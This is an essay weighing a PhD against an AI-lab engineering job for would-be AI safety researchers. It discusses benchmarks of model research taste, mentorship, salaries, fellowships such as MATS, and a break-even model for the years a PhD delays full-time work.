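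Their measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the ratio is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the figure. Among the leading models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

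So Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than good human researchers when someone else has set the problem and there is a clear score to improve. Safety researchers often have neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

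TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which is the part of taste a research lead needs most. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but the experts' submissions didn't either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test with a similar name, covers some of what is missing. *TASTE* asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

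Humans have a real lead here, but Baig and colleagues got the 77% only by having researchers discuss their disagreements and then keeping the clearest cases. Before the discussions, agreement between researchers was 53%. A PhD student who hopes to be hired for good taste in problems will be judged by people who may disagree about what good taste is. The test also counts the researchers' opinion as the right answer, so a model with better judgement would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

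People's lead over models in research taste may not last through a doctorate. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes four to six years would finish between 2031 and 2033, after the MATS interviewees' range of two to five years ends in late 2030. Extending the TasteVal trend over four years gives sixteen doublings, a factor of about 65,000. It would be rash to plan around that figure, but just as rash to assume that the trend will stop at the part of research a student is training for. Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that models may eventually learn it, as they have learned other things they were once bad at.

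At the end of 2026, the shortage benefits engineers who already have years of experience and can use agents well. It may end before a new graduate gains that experience or a new PhD student finishes their degree.

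## How to choose between a lab job and a PhD

The work a person wants to do is a better guide than a forecast of the job market, because nobody knows which skills the labs will be short of in 2032. People who want to run experiments within someone else's agenda are better off taking a good engineering job if they can get one. Even the best-known argument for doctorates in AI safety includes this concession. The choice is harder for people who want to set the agenda themselves.

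### Contributor or lead

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who enjoyed his own PhD, argues that research contributors learn to implement experiments faster on a strong engineering team than at a university. But learning to lead research typically takes around five years, and he thinks most people won't manage it by carrying out other people's projects.

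His main reason is feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone gets feedback on about two ideas a year. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one every week gets about fifty assessments a year, with reasons. At industry labs, leaders often set the research agenda, and a manager probably won't give an engineer much chance to practise on their own ideas.

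This only works if the mentor's judgments are good. The researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed about which proposal was better, so a student who learns to predict one adviser may mostly be learning that adviser's preferences. Gleave recommends learning from as many good researchers as possible. He also admits that a typical PhD does very little to teach students whether a successful project would matter for safety.

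80,000 Hours says that the "vast majority" of research leads have PhDs, but gives no count. Many of them presumably trained when labs expected research scientists to have doctorates, so the proportion partly reflects old hiring rules. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours says that contributors can become leads without a PhD.

Some people have come to lead research teams at AI labs without a PhD. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a post by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, says that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. The post doesn't name them, but Neel Nanda, who finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and, according to Wiblin, was leading a safety team there at 26. 80,000 Hours names Chris Olah as the head of interpretability research at Anthropic.

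Both work in interpretability, which may have helped them. Gleave says that experiments in that field give quick feedback, so lacking a mentor is less of a disadvantage there than elsewhere. Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck. An OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree commented on Gleave's post that they had published papers without much mentoring before joining the company, and now explore their own research directions with guidance from a manager. They warned readers not to generalise from such an unusual case.

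Another commenter thinks many PhDs make people worse researchers, because they teach bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes reward fraud, and that almost any other job is better preparation than a PhD under a poor adviser. Gleave agrees that some research groups are this bad and that students should avoid them, but he thinks even a mediocre PhD teaches habits like comparing against a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. The strongest experts in TasteVal also measured noise first, so the habit seems very valuable, though a careful engineering team can teach it too.

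None of these people has data comparing similar candidates who took different routes. Even so, the feedback argument gives a future research lead a good reason to choose a PhD with an excellent adviser over a job with no say in the research. Most people will be choosing between less extreme offers.

### Comparing the offers

Gleave notes that the best option on one route is usually much better than the typical option on another. He would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

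The mentor matters most. Applicants should ask an adviser's current and former students how often they see the adviser and what happens when they disagree. They should ask the same about a manager at a lab, where supervisors are scarce. A manager with 18 direct reports, like the one Ryan Kidd described at Anthropic, would need nine hours a week to meet each one for half an hour.

PhD students usually have more freedom to choose their research questions, but some professors hire a student for a specific grant-funded project, and others reject most ideas that aren't their own. When considering a lab, it helps to ask whether the newest hire at the same level chose their last project or someone else did. An engineer who is allowed to propose projects after six months has a better chance of becoming a lead than a student who spends four years on a project funded by somebody else's grant.

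Academics also have less computing power and usually can't see inside the most advanced models. The German post calls this a "medium-sized deal". Students can study interpretability, build evaluations or test ideas on models with around 7 billion parameters, but they need someone with a bigger budget to try those ideas at scale. The post's author often thought of experiments and dropped them for lack of computing power.

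It is worth settling the right to publish before signing a contract, because a lab may keep some results confidential. An engineer whose best work is secret will find it harder to apply for a PhD later. Gleave advises anyone who might go back to university to choose a job where they can publish and get a strong recommendation letter.

A lab job pays much more than a PhD. Stipends vary by university, but a stipend of $45,000 a year would total $225,000 over five years. Over the same period, a safety engineer would earn $870,000 at the bottom of Google DeepMind's posted US salary range and $1.75 million at the bottom of Anthropic's. These totals are before tax and exclude bonuses and equity.

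Going back to a stipend after earning a salary is also hard. Gleave observes that a new graduate who starts a PhD feels richer, while someone coming from industry takes a massive pay cut. He suggests keeping a strict budget so that spending doesn't rise to match the salary. People who might want a PhD in three years would do well to live on much less than they earn from the start.

Temperament matters too, because the long solitary stretches of a PhD make many students unhappy. Gleave thinks part of this unhappiness comes with any open-ended research, so someone who later leads research at a lab may face it as well. A master's thesis or a few months as a research assistant gives some idea of how a person will cope.

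### Whether to join a frontier lab at all

Some people who worry about AI think nobody who shares their worry should work at a frontier lab. They argue that a lab's main product is more capable AI, which nobody knows how to make safe, and that most safety work there makes the product more useful or gives the company an excuse to continue. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and which also made chatbots good enough to sell. They also doubt a new employee could steer the company, or would see enough secret information to be a useful whistleblower.

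In a 2023 review of jobs at AI labs, 80,000 Hours considers faster progress in AI capabilities probably harmful overall. It advises people to avoid some jobs, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they feel very good about the lab. But it thinks safety jobs can mainly reduce risk, because a careful lab can study the most advanced systems, test them for danger and warn others. It also warns that people can drift towards their colleagues' views without being persuaded by any argument.

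The objection is much stronger against a pre-training job than against a job testing whether a model deceives its users. It also applies to some academic work, since a lab can use a published technique as easily as one its own staff invented. Someone who still finds it convincing can weigh a PhD against jobs at nonprofits or government institutes, where an engineer can do safety research without helping to build the models.

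### What five years of delay costs

A PhD also delays full-time work. To illustrate how much that might matter, suppose the chance that safety research by humans is still useful halves every *h* years, so that it is 50% after *h* years and 25% after 2*h*.

Someone who takes a lab job today can expect a certain total amount of useful research time. After a PhD of *T* years, the fraction *q* = 2^(−*T*/*h*) of that total is left. Let *r* be the value of a year of PhD research compared with a year of lab research, and let *m* be the factor by which the PhD multiplies the value of the person's later work. If the lab route is worth 1, the PhD route is worth *r*(1 − *q*) + *mq*. The two are equal when

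*m* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 2^(*T*/*h*)

For a five-year PhD, this gives:

| Half-life | Expected research time left after the PhD | Break-even *m* if PhD research is useless (*r* = 0) | Break-even *m* if it is worth half as much (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 |

One commenter on Gleave's post suggested that a PhD could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, because a few researchers produce most of the value. If so, the PhD is easily worth the time at a half-life of five years, and falls just short at three years if the student does nothing useful in the meantime. But nobody has measured how much a PhD improves someone's research.

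The topic of the PhD is easier to control. If the student's research is as useful as lab work, delaying a lab job loses nothing, and any improvement in skill is a gain. A student who spends five years on an unrelated topic, planning to switch to safety afterwards, loses all the safety work they could have done in that time.

The formula assumes that the person already has a lab offer, which most applicants don't. Suppose an applicant would need two years to get one and would do nothing useful in that time. With a half-life of five years and PhD research worth half as much as lab work, the break-even multiplier falls from 1.5 to about 1.02, so almost any benefit from the PhD would justify it.

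The formula also leaves out what people learn at work, and including it would favour the lab. In the same example, if five years as an engineer would double the value of someone's later research, the PhD has to multiply that value by 2.5 instead of 1.5.

The right half-life is uncertain. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at 60%. If the yearly risk is constant, this implies a half-life of about two years and break-even figures of 5.7 and 3.3. Two years is probably too short, because people might still do useful safety research after AI research and development is automated.

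For someone who can't decide between a short and a long half-life, the long one should count for more because it leaves far more years in which to use the extra skill. If half-lives of three and ten years seem equally likely, the break-even multiplier for a PhD with no useful research is 1.6, much closer to the ten-year figure than to the three-year one. Todd similarly argues that young people can do little if everything happens by 2029 and may do better to plan for a somewhat later date. That is a reason to build skills, but a good job can build them too.

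80,000 Hours thinks that fit with a particular PhD matters more than timelines, partly because students can do useful work during the PhD and can leave if the situation changes. Alex Lawsen, one of its advisers, argued this in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. A commenter agreed that fit matters but didn't think the title's claim followed from that. With a half-life of ten years, Lawsen's view is easy to accept, because a slightly better PhD supervisor could make up for the delay. With a half-life of three years, the supervisor would have to be extraordinary, or the research would have to be useful from early on.

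### Applying to both and trying a fellowship

People who can't decide should apply to both, since applying doesn't commit them to either. PhD admissions follow a fixed calendar. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that applicants wait almost a year to start, and that those who miss a round wait another year. Someone who plans to apply to PhDs only if the labs turn them down may therefore lose a year.

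A safety fellowship gives better evidence about which to choose than another few months of thinking. Anthropic runs one that lasts four months and doesn't require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Its mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic.

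In its April 2026 posting, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Four months at that rate pay roughly $65,000, more than a whole year of the example stipend above. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows find out whether they like research, but they mostly use public models and tools, so they learn less about working in a lab's large codebase.

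MATS's winter 2027 programme offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. It also covers the cost of a J-1 visa, which admits exchange visitors to the United States. MATS reports that 75% of participants from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway, since MATS chose them for their promise.

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to an unpublished count from spring 2026, and MATS accepts about 4–7%. A rejection is weak evidence about ability. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several cohorts, found that applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated the fellows. Mentors only rated people who got in, however, so the test might have looked more useful if MATS had also admitted people with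 low scores.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one successful application. The applicant had written three papers on mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience on their résumé. They applied to nine MATS research groups, and eight rejected them, as had two other fellowships. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them, and they gave up a place on a master's course to join it. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the application but only about two on the first stage, so most people who are rejected early lose only a few hours.

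### Self-tests now that agents can code

80,000 Hours still quotes two older tests of whether someone is ready for an engineering job. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

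When people wrote the code themselves, they could hardly produce a working reproduction or get a pull request accepted without understanding the system and working out why it kept failing. A coding agent can now do much of this for them, so either result shows less about the person who submitted it. Someone who can explain every decision in the work has still learned a lot.

Fellowships and labs have both changed their selection tests accordingly. The MATS applicant had to write good evaluations of a language model's answers in one test, and in another had to give explanations for a fictional AI-related problem and rank what to investigate next.

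A better self-test today might be to pick a surprising claim in a recent safety paper and write down what would make it false. The person can then have an agent reproduce the experiment, check the agent's code, repeat the runs to see how much the results vary, and try one follow-up that the paper doesn't suggest. If they enjoy making the experiment work, they will probably like being a contributor. Someone who wants to lead research should also write several one- or two-page proposals and ask safety researchers which they would drop. Wanting to keep writing proposals is a better reason to do a PhD than just having liked university.

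### When either route goes wrong

Some trouble is normal in the first year of a PhD, when students often work on other people's ideas. Gleave suggests that students move to their own ideas after a year or two. By the third year, it's a bad sign if the adviser still picks every project, or if the student can't name anyone outside the group who would use the results. Talking to the adviser, finding a second mentor, or spending a summer at a lab or safety nonprofit may help. If none of this works, the student should consider changing advisers or leaving.

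The German post is by someone who decided, before starting their PhD, to review it later and be prepared to quit. By then they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work, so they left. They say leaving turned out very well. Nanda likewise told Wiblin that people should treat a PhD as a place to learn and leave early if a better opportunity comes along.

An engineer who wants to become a lead should worry if, after two years at a lab, they have worked only on other people's experiments and had no chance to try their own ideas. They can ask to run one small project from the question to the write-up, and change teams if their manager keeps putting it off. If the lab lets them publish, they can also build the record they would need for a PhD.

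It's more serious if the job has drifted from safety towards making the next model more capable, or if the engineer has stopped objecting to things that would have bothered them a year earlier. 80,000 Hours recommends staying in touch with safety researchers outside the company and keeping at least six to twelve months of living costs in savings. With that much saved, an engineer can resign before finding another job.
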